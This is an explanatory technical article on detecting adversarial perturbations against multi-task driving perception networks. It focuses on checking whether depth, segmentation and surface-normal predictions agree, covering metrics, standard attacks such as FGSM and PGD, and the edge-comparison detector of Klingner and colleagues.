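# Detecting adversarial perturbations by checking whether depth and segmentation agree

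## Multi-task driving networks and adversarial perturbations

A multi-task neural network makes several kinds of prediction from the same input. In a car, the input is usually a camera image, and the network predicts how far away each point in the scene is, which parts are road and which are people, and where the other vehicles are. Like nearly all neural networks that interpret images, these networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the image, often too small to notice, that make the predictions badly wrong. Someone who knows how a network works can compute such a change.

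A multi-task network's predictions all describe the same scene, so they should be consistent with each other. If the segmentation map shows the outline of a van, the depth map should show a jump in distance at about the same place. Some researchers have proposed treating inconsistencies as a sign of adversarial perturbations.

### What the networks predict, and the scores

Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. The usual score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, take the pixels that the network labels correctly (TP), the pixels it wrongly gives to the class (FP) and the pixels of the class that it misses (FN). Then

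IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

and mIoU is the average over classes. If 100 pixels show a person and the network marks 100 pixels as person, 80 of them rightly, the IoU is 80/120, or 67%. The score is stricter than it looks. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, tried giving each pixel position its most common class whatever the image, and got roughly 10%. On the same dataset a very small recent network, which Qaseem, Kamal and Aman (2026), in *EGRNet*, designed for cheap hardware, reaches 65.28%. A larger one that Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, used for their experiments reaches 78.93%.

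Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance to the scene at every pixel of a single camera image. One common score is the share of pixels where the predicted and true distances differ by a factor of less than 1.25, written δ < 1.25. For a car 20 metres away, any prediction between 16 and 25 metres passes. A related output is the surface normal, which is the direction the surface faces at each pixel. For example, a flat road faces up and a house front faces sideways.

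Object detection draws a labelled box around each object. Instance segmentation gives each object its own pixel mask, so two parked cars that overlap in the image get two masks, where semantic segmentation would produce one patch of "car". Researchers score both tasks with mean average precision (mAP). The network gives each detection a confidence score, and a detection counts as correct if its IoU with a true object of the same class exceeds a set threshold. Lowering the confidence cut-off finds more true objects but also lets in more false detections. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of true objects found), and mAP averages it over classes and often over several IoU thresholds. Scores well below 50% are normal. The driving network *AurigaNet* (2026) reaches 47.6% on traffic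 objects. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) tested six object detectors, which scored between 28.7% and 31.8% on clean images.

Four datasets supply most of the evidence:

- KITTI consists of driving recordings from Karlsruhe, mostly suburban traffic, and is a standard benchmark for depth.
- Cityscapes contains street images from 50 cities, most of them German, with careful pixel labels in 19 scored classes for 5,000 images.
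- BDD100K is a large American driving dataset, from which Chen and colleagues took 1,000 images that have both boxes and masks.
- Taskonomy shows building interiors instead of streets, with labels for some two dozen tasks, depth and surface normals among them.

### One encoder, several decoders

In a typical multi-task network, an encoder reduces the image to a coarse grid of numerical features, and a separate decoder for each task turns those features into that task's output. Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, used a ResNet-18 encoder, a common and fairly small image network, with two decoders of identical design, one for segmentation and one for depth. Each decoder has ten convolutional layers and also takes in encoder features at matching resolutions, which preserves fine detail. One pass through the network produces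 both maps. Neither decoder receives the other's output, so at run time the two predictions share only the image and the encoder.

The two tasks can use different training images. Klingner and colleagues trained the segmentation decoder on Cityscapes and the depth decoder on KITTI, with six images from each in every batch. They didn't need measured distances to train the depth decoder. Instead, they used the predicted depth to project one video frame onto its neighbour and trained the network to reduce the mismatch between the projected frame and the real one.

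In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Sobh, Hamed and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Valeo used a network with one encoder and four decoders, for distance, segmentation, motion and object detection.

Multi-task networks appeal to carmakers mainly because they are economical. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Pourpanah and colleagues, 2025) reports that separate models cost more to develop and run, and make it harder to process images as fast as the camera captures them. In one comparison from the survey, three small single-task models for drivable area, lane lines and objects have 9.68 million parameters in total, while a multi-task network covers all three tasks with 4.43 million and better overall accuracy. Power use also matters. The smallest network in *Fieldable Low-Light Multi-Task Perception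 via Foundation-Model-Assisted Domain Adaptation* (2025) produces segmentation and depth together at 8.1 images per second on a small embedded computer that draws 7.28 watts.

Accuracy can improve too, because what the encoder learns for one task may help with another. Klingner and colleagues' network scored 45.2% mIoU on KITTI when trained for segmentation alone and 50.1% when trained for both segmentation and depth. Its depth accuracy, measured as the share of pixels with δ < 1.25, rose from 87.8% to 89.4%. Such gains are not guaranteed. Wang and colleagues describe "negative transfer", where unrelated tasks reduce each other's performance, and a seesaw effect, where improving one task makes another worse.

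Some cars use a separate encoder for each task instead of a shared one. Chen and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm ran one model per task so that their detector would work with either design, and they suggest that separate encoders may be safer against attack.

### How to compute a perturbation

Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, which gives 255 steps from black to full brightness. A change of one or two steps is invisible but can still have a large effect on a network's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this using a weighted sum. A unit in the network multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the sum by εmn. The change therefore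 grows with the number of inputs, even though each input moves only by ε. A colour image of 640 by 192 pixels, the size that Klingner and colleagues used, has 368,640 values. With an average weight size of 0.01, shifting each value by one step of 1/255 in this way changes the sum by about 14.5, whereas random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the perturbed image x′ from the clean image x in one step:

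x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, θ is the network's weights, and y is the correct answer. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising each colour value would raise or lower the error. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves each value by ε in the direction that raises the error. This takes about as much computation as one training step. In the best-known demonstration, a perturbation no larger than the smallest step of an 8-bit image, as the network encoded it, changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph.

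The formula also applies to tasks other than classifying whole images. For segmentation, an attacker averages the loss over all pixels, and for depth, the loss is the error in distance. A single-task attack computes the perturbation from one task's loss, while a joint attack uses the sum of the losses from two or more tasks.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, and after each step brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original. It usually does more damage than FGSM for the same ε because it recomputes the gradient at each step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks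 would not find much higher losses. PGD has since become the standard test of robustness.

Goodfellow and colleagues define the perturbation strength ε as the largest change to any single value, while Klingner and colleagues define it as the root mean square of the change over all values and report strengths from 1 to 32 in units of 1/255. FGSM changes every value by the same amount, so the two definitions agree for that attack. When a perturbation changes some pixels more than others, the largest change is bigger than the root mean square, so the same ε sets a different limit under each definition.

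### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the network's design and weights, and can compute gradients exactly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit images and see the results. Gray-box attackers fall in between. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), notes that white-box attacks rely on very strong assumptions and are mainly used to test a system against the worst case. Its definition of white-box also includes adaptive attacks, where the attacker knows about the defence and plans around it.

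Many papers on detection use "white-box" more narrowly. Maag and Fischer, for example, give the attacker full access to the segmentation network but assume that the detector stays secret. Such an attacker does not try to evade the detector, so a high detection rate is weak evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who does.

Black-box attackers can estimate the gradient by trial and error, or compute a perturbation on a model of their own and hope that it carries over. Sobh and colleagues estimated the gradient. At each step they made 25 slightly different noisy copies of the image, ran them all through the network, and moved towards the copies that did the most harm. The resulting perturbations were larger than the white-box ones. Early evidence on whether perturbations carry over is conflicting. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation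 and Object Detection*, found that perturbations carried over between differently built networks and even between recognition tasks, more so when they added several perturbations together. But *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) reported that perturbations which succeeded on at least 96% of pixels in one segmentation model rarely worked on another.

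An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong answer by raising the loss for the true one, while a targeted attack tries to cause a particular answer by lowering the loss for that answer. Sobh and colleagues chose targets that would matter on a road, such as making near pixels appear far away or removing vehicles from the segmentation. Maag and Fischer tested an attack that deletes pedestrians from the segmentation map and leaves the rest of the map unchanged.

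### Withstanding an attack and noticing one

A robust network still produces the correct output when an image is perturbed. Engineers mainly make networks robust through adversarial training, in which they compute perturbations throughout training and train the network to produce the correct output despite them. This tends to reduce accuracy on clean images. When Chen and colleagues hardened an object detector with a related method called RobustDet, its mAP under attack rose from 0.18% to 6.2%, but its mAP on clean images fell from 30.2% to 19.8%. They thought further tuning could reduce this loss.

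Detection is a less demanding goal, because the predictions may be wrong as long as something flags the image. Klingner and colleagues use the alarm to warn the car's planning system that the network's output is unreliable. The planner could then discard the frame, rely more on radar or other sensors, slow down, or ask a human driver to take over. The alarm does not repair the predictions, so a car with no other source of information must either stop or continue without reliable information.

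Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a classifier with a reliable alarm for perturbations up to strength ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. Reliable here means that the classifier labels the clean image correctly without raising the alarm and, for every perturbation up to ε, either gives the right label or raises the alarm. The new classifier receives an image with a perturbation of at most ε/2 and keeps the original classifier's label if the alarm stays silent. If the alarm goes off, it searches all images within ε/2 of the one it received for one that passes. The search always succeeds because the clean original is among them. Any image it finds is within ε of the original and has passed the alarm, so its label must be right.

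The search is far too slow to run in practice, and the proof concerns one label per image, so it does not apply directly to depth maps. The proof is still useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr reviewed 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them, if they worked as reported, implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Later tests broke many of them completely. A detector for driving networks that reports near-perfect detection rates deserves the same suspicion until someone has seriously tried to break it.

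### Why detectors for classifiers do not carry over

Most work on detection has dealt with image classification. Klingner and colleagues list three approaches: training an extra network to spot perturbed images, analysing the classifier's output, and looking for unusual activity in its inner layers. They note that these approaches often depend on the form of a classifier's output or on its architecture.

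The more obvious obstacle is the size of the output. A classifier produces one list of class probabilities per image, and a simple detector can check whether that list is unusually uncertain. A segmentation network produces such a list for every pixel, about two million for a full Cityscapes image, and the detector has to combine them into one decision. Maag and Fischer averaged three measures of uncertainty over the image and added the mean probability of each class. With 19 classes, this gives 22 numbers, which they passed to a small classifier. The approach worked well in their tests, with average detection accuracy of up to 100% in some settings. However, averaging makes local attacks harder to detect. If a perturbation doubles the uncertainty in the 1% of pixels that show a pedestrian and no others, the average rises by only about 1%.

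A depth network may not output probabilities that a detector can average. The depth decoder of Klingner and colleagues, for example, outputs one distance per pixel with no measure of confidence. A detector that reads inner layers does not need these probabilities. Qaseem and colleagues built one into their segmentation network. It measures the overall size of the activations in one layer and flags the image if that size is more than two standard deviations from its mean on clean images. However, it requires access to the network's inner layers and new reference values for each network.

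Unlike a single label, dense predictions are laid out in space, so two of them made from the same image can be overlaid and compared. Klingner and colleagues compare edges across the image, the depth map and the segmentation map, and Chen and colleagues compare object boxes with object masks.

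## What it means for depth, segmentation and surface normals to agree

Comparing two predictions is useful only if correct predictions have to match in some way. *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency* (Zamir, Sax et al., 2020) illustrates this with a ball. If an object detector finds a ball in one part of an image and a depth network predicts a flat surface there, at least one of them is wrong. This check does not require knowing the true scene, so a car could run it while driving. But a mismatch does not show which prediction is wrong, and two wrong predictions can match, as when the detector misses the ball and the depth network predicts a flat surface in its place.

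The argument also needs a reliable rule linking the two outputs, such as the rule that balls are never flat. In a street scene, the rule linking segmentation to depth has many exceptions. The rule linking depth to surface normals is exact, but it is hard to apply to the noisy output of a real network.

### Object boundaries and jumps in depth

Solid objects hide what is behind them. Suppose a car is parked 10 metres from the camera, and a house behind it is 30 metres from the camera. At the car's outline, one pixel shows the car and the next shows the house. The segmentation class and the depth both change between these two pixels, from car to building and from 10 to 30 metres, whatever the colours or lighting.

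Many edges in a photograph have other causes. Pu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *RINDNet*, sort edges by their physical cause, following the vision scientist David Marr:

- At a depth edge, the distance jumps. These edges often coincide with the outlines of objects.
- At a normal edge, the surface changes direction but the distance does not jump, as where a building meets the ground.
- At a reflectance edge, the material or colour changes on a smooth surface.
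- At an illumination edge, the light changes, as at the border of a shadow.

They labelled 500 photographs in this way. Pairs of annotators agreed closely, with an IoU between 0.92 and 0.97 depending on the type of edge, and only about 2% of pixels needed more than one label. The physical cause of an edge is therefore usually clear. However, a segmentation network is trained to find changes of class, which can occur at any of these edges or at none of them. Even perfect outputs would differ in some common situations:

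| Scene | Class changes? | Depth jumps? | Normal changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car in front of a house | yes | yes | usually |
| Kerb between road and pavement | yes | hardly | yes |
| Painted lane marking | depends on the classes | no | no |
| One car partly hiding another | no | yes | often |
| Shadow on the road | no | no | no |
| Poster of a person on a wall | depends on the labelling rules | no | no |

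From a camera on the road, the road surface, the face of the kerb and the pavement appear joined without a gap, so distance changes continuously from one to the next. A correct depth map therefore has no sharp edge at the kerb, even though a correct segmentation map does. Cityscapes includes lane markings in the road class, but a network with a separate class for them would produce class boundaries on a flat surface.

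The two cars show the opposite case, a large jump in depth without a segmentation edge. One car is 10 metres away and partly hides the other at 20 metres, but Klingner and colleagues define a segmentation edge as two neighbouring pixels with different classes, and both cars have the same class. Instance segmentation would separate the two cars, but their network does not perform it.

Pu and colleagues count the edges inside a painting as reflectance edges because the canvas is flat, even though people see depth in the picture. If a segmentation network labels a poster as a person and the depth network correctly predicts a flat wall, the predictions conflict as they do with the ball, even though there is no attacker.

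Distance from the camera can also make the depth change at an object's boundary very small. Pu and colleagues treat the windows of a faraway building as reflectance edges, because the gap between window and wall is tiny compared with the distance to the camera. Likewise, a pedestrian standing half a metre in front of a wall 60 metres away produces a clear change of class but a change in depth of less than 1%.

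A mismatch at one boundary is therefore weak evidence of an attack. A detector has to measure how well the edges match over the whole image and compare that score with typical scores for clean images. In Klingner and colleagues' tests, the score for segmentation and depth on clean images averaged only 0.44 out of 1.

### Calculating surface normals from depth

A depth map contains enough information to calculate the surface normals, except where the depth jumps. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *D2NT*, derive a compact formula. Let z be the depth at the pixel in column u and row v, let (u₀, v₀) be the centre of the image, and let fₓ and f_y be the camera's focal lengths in pixels. The pixel then shows a point at

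x = z(u − u₀)/fₓ, y = z(v − v₀)/f_y.

If the surface is flat around that point, its normal (nₓ, n_y, n_z) satisfies nₓx + n_y y + n_z z + d = 0 for some constant d. Substituting x and y, and then differentiating with respect to u and v, gives the normal up to a common factor:

n = ( −fₓ z_u, −f_y z_v, z + (u − u₀) z_u + (v − v₀) z_v )

Here z_u and z_v are the rates at which depth changes per pixel across and down the image. Only the direction of n matters, so we can rescale it and choose its sign so that it points towards the camera's side of the surface.

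Take a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, pointing straight ahead, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. In the middle column, 100 rows below the centre of the image, the road is 1.5 × 1,000 / 100 = 15 metres away. One row further down, it is about 0.15 metres nearer. So z_u = 0, z_v = −0.15, and

n = (0, 150, 15 − 100 × 0.15) = (0, 150, 0).

This vector is vertical, so the surface faces up, as a road should.

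Now suppose the same pixel shows a wall standing across the road, also 15 metres away. Every nearby pixel has the same depth, so both rates of change are zero and n = (0, 0, 15). This vector lies along the camera's viewing direction, so the surface faces the camera. Only the neighbouring depths distinguish the wall from the road.

Depth and surface normals would contradict each other if, for example, an attack made the depth decoder predict a constant 15 metres over a stretch of road while a separate decoder still correctly predicted normals that face up. The normals calculated from the depth map would face the camera, at 90° to the predicted ones. A detector could measure this angle at every pixel and raise an alarm when the average is unusually large.

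The check requires a network that predicts surface normals separately from depth. *SNE-RoadSeg+* (2021), a method for finding drivable road, calculates its normals from the depth map, so they agree with it even when it is wrong.

Noise is a bigger difficulty, because the formula depends on small differences between neighbouring pixels. With the camera above, one pixel covers 1.5 centimetres of a wall 15 metres away. If the predicted depths of two neighbouring pixels near the centre of the image differ by 5 centimetres, the calculated normal tilts by about 73°. That difference is 0.3% of the distance, while the usual accuracy score, δ < 1.25, would count a depth as correct even if it were off by several metres. A depth network can therefore score well and still produce useless normals. A detector would have to smooth the depth map first, which would also remove some of the effects of an attack.

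The formula also fails at depth jumps, where neighbouring pixels belong to different surfaces. A check on normals would therefore work best inside surfaces, while comparing edges works best at their borders. Feng and colleagues reduce the problem by giving less weight to neighbours across a jump. On computer-generated scenes, versions of their method had average errors of about 1° on the easiest set and 10° to 13° on the hardest. They avoided real scenes because the "true" normals in public datasets usually come from fitting planes to measured points and are unreliable.

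Even a perfect check on normals would miss a dangerous error in which the network doubles every depth in the image. All three components of n would double and its direction would stay the same, so a car 10 metres away would appear 20 metres away without any conflict between depth and normals. Klingner and colleagues' edge comparison would miss this error too, because it divides inverse depth by its average over the image. Moving a single object further away can also leave the normals inside its outline unchanged. For the same reason, normals alone do not determine depth, so *Discontinuity-aware Normal Integration for Generic Central Camera Models* (2025) has to model the jumps between surfaces explicitly to reconstruct depth from normals.

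### Learning how the tasks are related

Formulas like this one exist for only a few pairs of tasks. Zamir and colleagues instead trained neural networks to convert one kind of output into another, for example depth into normals. Their method works for any two tasks that are statistically related, even if nobody can write down the relation.

The main principle is that different routes to the same output should give the same result. A network can predict normals directly from the image. It can also predict depth or a map of the shading first, and let a second network convert that into normals. If the routes give different normals, at least one of the predictions or conversions must be wrong.

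During training, they penalised disagreement between routes as well as ordinary errors. For two tasks, the basic loss is

|f₁(x) − y₁| + |f₁₂(f₁(x)) − f₂(x)| + |f₂(x) − y₂|,

where x is the image, f₁ and f₂ predict the two outputs, y₁ and y₂ are the correct answers, and f₁₂ converts the first output into the second. The middle term is the disagreement. In practice they replaced it with |f₁₂(f₁(x)) − f₁₂(y₁)|, which puts the prediction and the correct answer through the same conversion. An imperfect conversion network then does not penalise a correct prediction. They trained on Taskonomy's indoor images, using routes of up to three steps.

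To measure disagreement on a new image, they defined the *consistency energy*. For output k, with n outputs in total, it is

Energy_k(x) = 1/(n − 1) · Σ_{i≠k} ( |f_ik(f_i(x)) − f_k(x)| − μ_i ) / σ_i.

Each term compares the direct prediction of output k with the prediction made through output i. The formula subtracts μ_i, the average difference for that route over the dataset, and divides by the standard deviation σ_i. Suppose normals predicted through depth usually differ from the direct ones by 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If they differ by 0.08 on a new image, that route contributes 3 to the average. The energy therefore measures how unusual the disagreement is, which allows for tasks that never match perfectly. Calculating it does not require the correct answers.

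On Taskonomy's test images, the energy correlated with the actual error at 0.67. That is strong for a measure computed without the correct answers, but it explains only about 45% of the variation in error (0.67²). Some predictions were therefore consistent but still rather inaccurate.

In the same study, Zamir and colleagues found that decoders sharing an encoder do not automatically agree, even though they work from the same features. A network with a shared encoder was far less consistent than networks trained for consistency. When the researchers converted predicted normals into depth, the error against the true depth was 8.78 for the shared-encoder network, 8.17 for separately trained networks and 4.32 for those trained for consistency (average absolute errors, multiplied by 100). The separately trained networks and the consistent ones had almost the same direct error in their normals,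 5.95 and 6.08, so good accuracy on one task did not guarantee agreement with another. Designers who want a sensitive consistency check have reason to train for consistency explicitly, as Klingner and colleagues did with edges.

### Unusual images and attacked images

Zamir and colleagues also used the energy to recognise images unlike the training data. They mixed indoor images from Taskonomy with street scenes from the driving dataset ApolloScape and frames from the video game Doom. The energy separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUC of 0.95, so a random unfamiliar image had higher energy than a random familiar one about 95% of the time. A standard method for spotting anomalies scored 0.51, barely better than chance.

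Zamir and colleagues report an AUC of 0.95 in the preprint and in both the abstract and the results of the full conference paper. The abstract on the conference proceedings' website incorrectly gives 0.99.

This result provides little evidence about attacks, because no image contained an adversarial perturbation. The street scenes were ordinary photographs that counted as unusual only because the networks were trained on building interiors. The researchers left defence against attacks to future work.

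Their explanation for the result also applies less well to attacks. They argue that the routes fail in different ways on an unfamiliar image, so their results diverge. Blur and unfamiliar scenes aren't designed to cause particular errors, so they would produce a wrong depth map and wrong normals that matched only by coincidence. An attacker, however, can search for a perturbation that makes several outputs wrong in matching ways. Only tests with attacks can measure how hard that is.

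A consistency alarm may also go off in fog or at night without an attack. The alarm can still be useful, because predictions may be unreliable in those conditions too, but it does not prove that an attack occurred.

### Agreement within one task, and merging predictions

Some methods look for disagreement without comparing tasks. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* describes a detector that needs only a segmentation network. It cuts two overlapping patches from the image, each 512 pixels wide and shifted by 32 to 64 pixels, segments them separately, and calculates the mIoU between the two results where the patches overlap. A pixel's label depends partly on its surroundings, and a perturbation computed for the whole image tends to weaken when the surroundings change. The two results therefore differ more on attacked images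 than on clean ones.

Against the Houdini attack on Cityscapes, a single pair of patches gave an AUC between 0.92 and 0.97, and averaging over five or more pairs raised it to 1. Under an adaptive attack that targeted the whole image and a random selection of patches together, the AUC stayed close to 1, while that of a simpler detector based on blurring the image fell to 0 in some settings. The researchers attribute the difference to the detector's random choice of patches, which the attacker cannot predict.

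However, the attacks in these tests were very conspicuous. On Cityscapes they replaced the entire segmentation map with a picture of Hello Kitty or a single colour. A perturbation that removed one pedestrian would change much less of the area where each pair of patches overlaps. The method also takes a lot of computation, because five pairs of patches require ten extra passes through the network, while comparing the outputs of a multi-task network requires none.

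Agreement between patches shows that the network's answer is stable when the surroundings change, but not that the answer fits the shape of the scene. If the network misses a pedestrian in both patches, the patches agree perfectly, even though a depth map might still show a person-shaped bump in front of a wall.

Disagreement can also help to improve a prediction. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, a follow-up to the work on consistency energy, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) made several filtered versions of an image, including blurred, greyscale and edge-only versions. A separate network for each version predicted the desired output and estimated its uncertainty at every pixel. They then averaged the predictions, giving more weight to the more certain ones.

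The tests used indoor images and an iterated version of FGSM. At ε = 16, the strongest attack tested, merging reduced the depth error from 9.80 to 6.75 and the surface normal error from 14.37 to 12.77, compared with a single ordinary network (again average absolute errors, multiplied by 100). An ensemble of networks that differed only in their random starting points did no better than the single network, so the variety of the inputs seems to have mattered. Networks adversarially trained on the same attacks did much better than merging, with errors of 2.74 for depth and 5.53 for normals. Merging therefore recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and the method gives no warning when it fails.

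### What researchers have tested on driving images

No published detector appears to use surface normals to catch adversarial attacks on driving images. The nearest evidence comes from indoor scenes. Zamir and colleagues tested normals on unusual images that had not been attacked, and Yeo and colleagues tested them under attack but did not test a detector. Checking normals against depth is therefore a reasonable proposal, but it has no detection rate to support it.

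On driving images, researchers have instead tested comparing edges and comparing object boxes with masks. Chen and colleagues count a box and a mask as consistent only if they overlap enough and have the same label. This avoids the problem of two overlapping cars, but it doesn't use depth or normals, so an attack that changed only the predicted distances would not affect the score.

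## How the detector compares edges, step by step

The detector of Klingner and colleagues works in four steps. First, the network predicts a depth map and a segmentation map. Second, the detector uses simple arithmetic to extract edges from both maps and from the camera image. Third, it computes a similarity score for each pair of edge sets. Fourth, it takes a vote based on the scores to decide whether to raise the alarm. The last three steps use no neural network and need only three thresholds set in advance, so engineers can add the detector to an existing network that outputs depth and segmentation.

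### The network and its training

The two decoders come from an earlier network by the same group, which Klingner, Termöhlen and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, designed to estimate the depth of moving cars and pedestrians better. The segmentation decoder ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into class probabilities adding up to 1 at every pixel. The most probable class becomes the pixel's final class. The depth decoder produces a number σ between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and a fixed formula converts it into a depth d:

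d = 1 / (aσ + b)

Setting a = 9.99 and b = 0.01 keeps the depth between 0.1 and 100. In effect, the decoder predicts inverse depth, 1/d, and the detector later takes its depth edges from inverse depth too. This conversion comes from Monodepth2, the network in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2018).

The segmentation loss is cross-entropy, weighted to balance common and rare classes. It is low when the network gives the true class a high probability. The depth loss measures the mismatch between projected and real video frames, combining differences in colour and local structure. It uses both the previous and the next frame and keeps the smaller mismatch at each pixel, because a point hidden in one neighbouring frame is often visible in the other.

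Both losses send gradients back into the shared encoder, and their balance matters. The encoder receives

g = 0.9 · g_depth + 0.1 · g_seg,

while each decoder receives its own gradient in full. In the 2020 experiments, simply adding the two losses gave a segmentation score of 42.6% mIoU on KITTI, slightly below the 43.1% of a network trained for segmentation alone. Weighting the gradients raised it to 48.6%.

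For the detector, Klingner and colleagues trained on about 29,000 KITTI images and the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. They ran 40 passes through the data with the Adam optimiser, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for the first 30 passes and 10⁻⁵ for the last 10.

### Three kinds of edge map

An edge is a difference between neighbouring pixels. Write ∂ for the value at the next pixel minus the value at the current one. The detector calculates each kind of edge twice, once down the image and once across it:

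- Image edges: e = (|∂R| + |∂G| + |∂B|) / 3, where R, G and B are the red, green and blue values on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Segmentation edges: e = 1 if the two pixels have different final classes, and e = 0 if they have the same class.
- Depth edges: e = |∂η̃|, where η = 1/d is the inverse depth and η̃ is η divided by its average over the whole image.

Dividing by the average removes the overall scale, which a network cannot learn from single-camera video. If every distance in the scene and the distance the camera travels between frames all doubled, the video would look the same. *Learning Depth from Monocular Videos using Direct Methods* (2017) showed that this ambiguity can also spoil training. Many networks are trained with an extra penalty on differences in inverse depth, and shrinking all inverse depths together always reduces that penalty. In one such network, the inverse depths shrank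 in every round of training until they reached zero. Dividing by the average stopped this. Later depth networks adopted the same step, and Klingner and colleagues took it from them.

Using inverse depth gives nearby objects more weight. Inverse depth differs by 0.067 m⁻¹ between a car at 10 metres and a wall at 30 metres, but by only 0.008 m⁻¹ between a car at 40 metres and a wall at 60 metres, so the same 20-metre gap produces an edge one eighth as strong. This suits driving, where an error about a nearby car is usually more urgent, but it also means the depth map contributes little to the comparison for distant objects.

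### A row of four pixels

Suppose a row of the image has only four pixels. The first two show a building 40 metres away and the last two show a car 10 metres away.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (metres) | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Inverse depth | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Divided by the average, 0.0625 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Final class | building | building | car | car |

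The normalised inverse depth changes only between pixels 2 and 3, where it jumps by 1.2. The class changes at the same place. Now suppose that a perturbation moves the predicted class boundary one pixel to the left, so that the network labels pixel 2 as car while the depth map stays correct:

| | Between 1 and 2 | Between 2 and 3 | Between 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth edge | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Segmentation edge, correct | 0 | 1 | 0 |
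| Segmentation edge, shifted | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The shifted map still has exactly one edge, with the same strength. Counting edges alone would not reveal the shift, so the score has to account for their positions.

### The similarity score

Klingner and colleagues use structural similarity (SSIM), a score that researchers developed to judge how much compression or noise damages a photograph. For two patches a and b at the same position in two images,

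SSIM = [(2μ_a μ_b + C₁) / (μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)] · [(2σ_ab + C₂) / (σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂)].

Here μ_a and μ_b are the averages of the two patches, σ_a² and σ_b² are their variances, and σ_ab is their covariance, which is positive if the two patches tend to be high at the same pixels. The first factor compares average brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Identical patches score 1, unrelated patterns score around 0, and opposite patterns score below 0.

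In the four-pixel example, the three edge values form one patch. For the correct segmentation, the averages are 0.33 and 0.4, the variances are 0.22 and 0.32, and the covariance is 0.27. Both factors come to 0.98, and the score is 0.97, just short of 1 because the depth edge is 1.2 and the segmentation edge is 1. The shift leaves the averages and variances unchanged, but the covariance falls to −0.13 and the score to −0.48.

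The detector uses the original version of SSIM, which *Understanding SSIM* (2020) describes in detail. It compares the edge maps in windows of 11 by 11 pixels, much larger than the three-value patch above. One window is centred on each pixel, and pixels near the centre of the window count more. If the same one-pixel shift runs along a long vertical boundary, the score is about −0.3 at the boundary and rises towards 1 further away, where both edge maps are flat. The detector averages the scores from all windows to get a single score for the image.

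The detector calculates this score for three pairs: image and segmentation, image and depth, and segmentation and depth. The first two are image–output pairs, which compare a prediction with the input image. The third is an output–output pair, which compares the predictions from two tasks.

### The thresholds and the vote

Each pair has its own threshold, which Klingner and colleagues set using images known to be clean. They calculate the pair's score for every clean image and place the threshold so that a chosen fraction γ of the scores lies below it. For KITTI they use 200 validation images, so a γ of 5% puts the threshold just above the tenth-lowest score.

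The detector flags a new image as perturbed if at least two of its three scores fall below their thresholds. Each edge map is used in two of the scores, so an attack that ruins only one map can still be detected. Ruining the segmentation map can lower the image–segmentation and segmentation–depth scores, and ruining the depth map can lower the image–depth and segmentation–depth scores.

Under this rule, the detector can also raise an alarm when segmentation and depth agree as well as usual, because the perturbation changes the image edges and can lower both image–output scores.

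Anyone rebuilding the detector needs to distinguish the false alarm rate of a single score from that of the vote. Suppose that each score falls below its threshold on 5% of clean images. If the three scores did so independently, at least two would be low together on only

3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

of clean images. If they always fell together, the vote would flag 5%. The real scores share edge maps, so they are probably related without moving in step. To get a detector that flags 5% of clean images, an engineer has to run the whole vote on clean images and adjust γ until the rate is right. With independent scores, γ would have to be about 13.5%.

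The comparison adds little computation because it consists of subtractions and averages over small windows. Klingner and colleagues ran their experiments on an Nvidia Tesla P100, a data-centre graphics card.

### Training the network to produce matching edges

A perturbation is easier to notice if the edges on clean images match well to begin with. Klingner and colleagues therefore added a third loss that rewards matching edges during training:

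J_con = 1 − (1/6N) · Σ SSIM

The formula divides by 6N because the sum runs over all N pixels, the three pairs and the two directions. The total loss is J_seg + J_depth + μ J_con. Since μ is only 0.003, the segmentation and depth losses still dominate the training.

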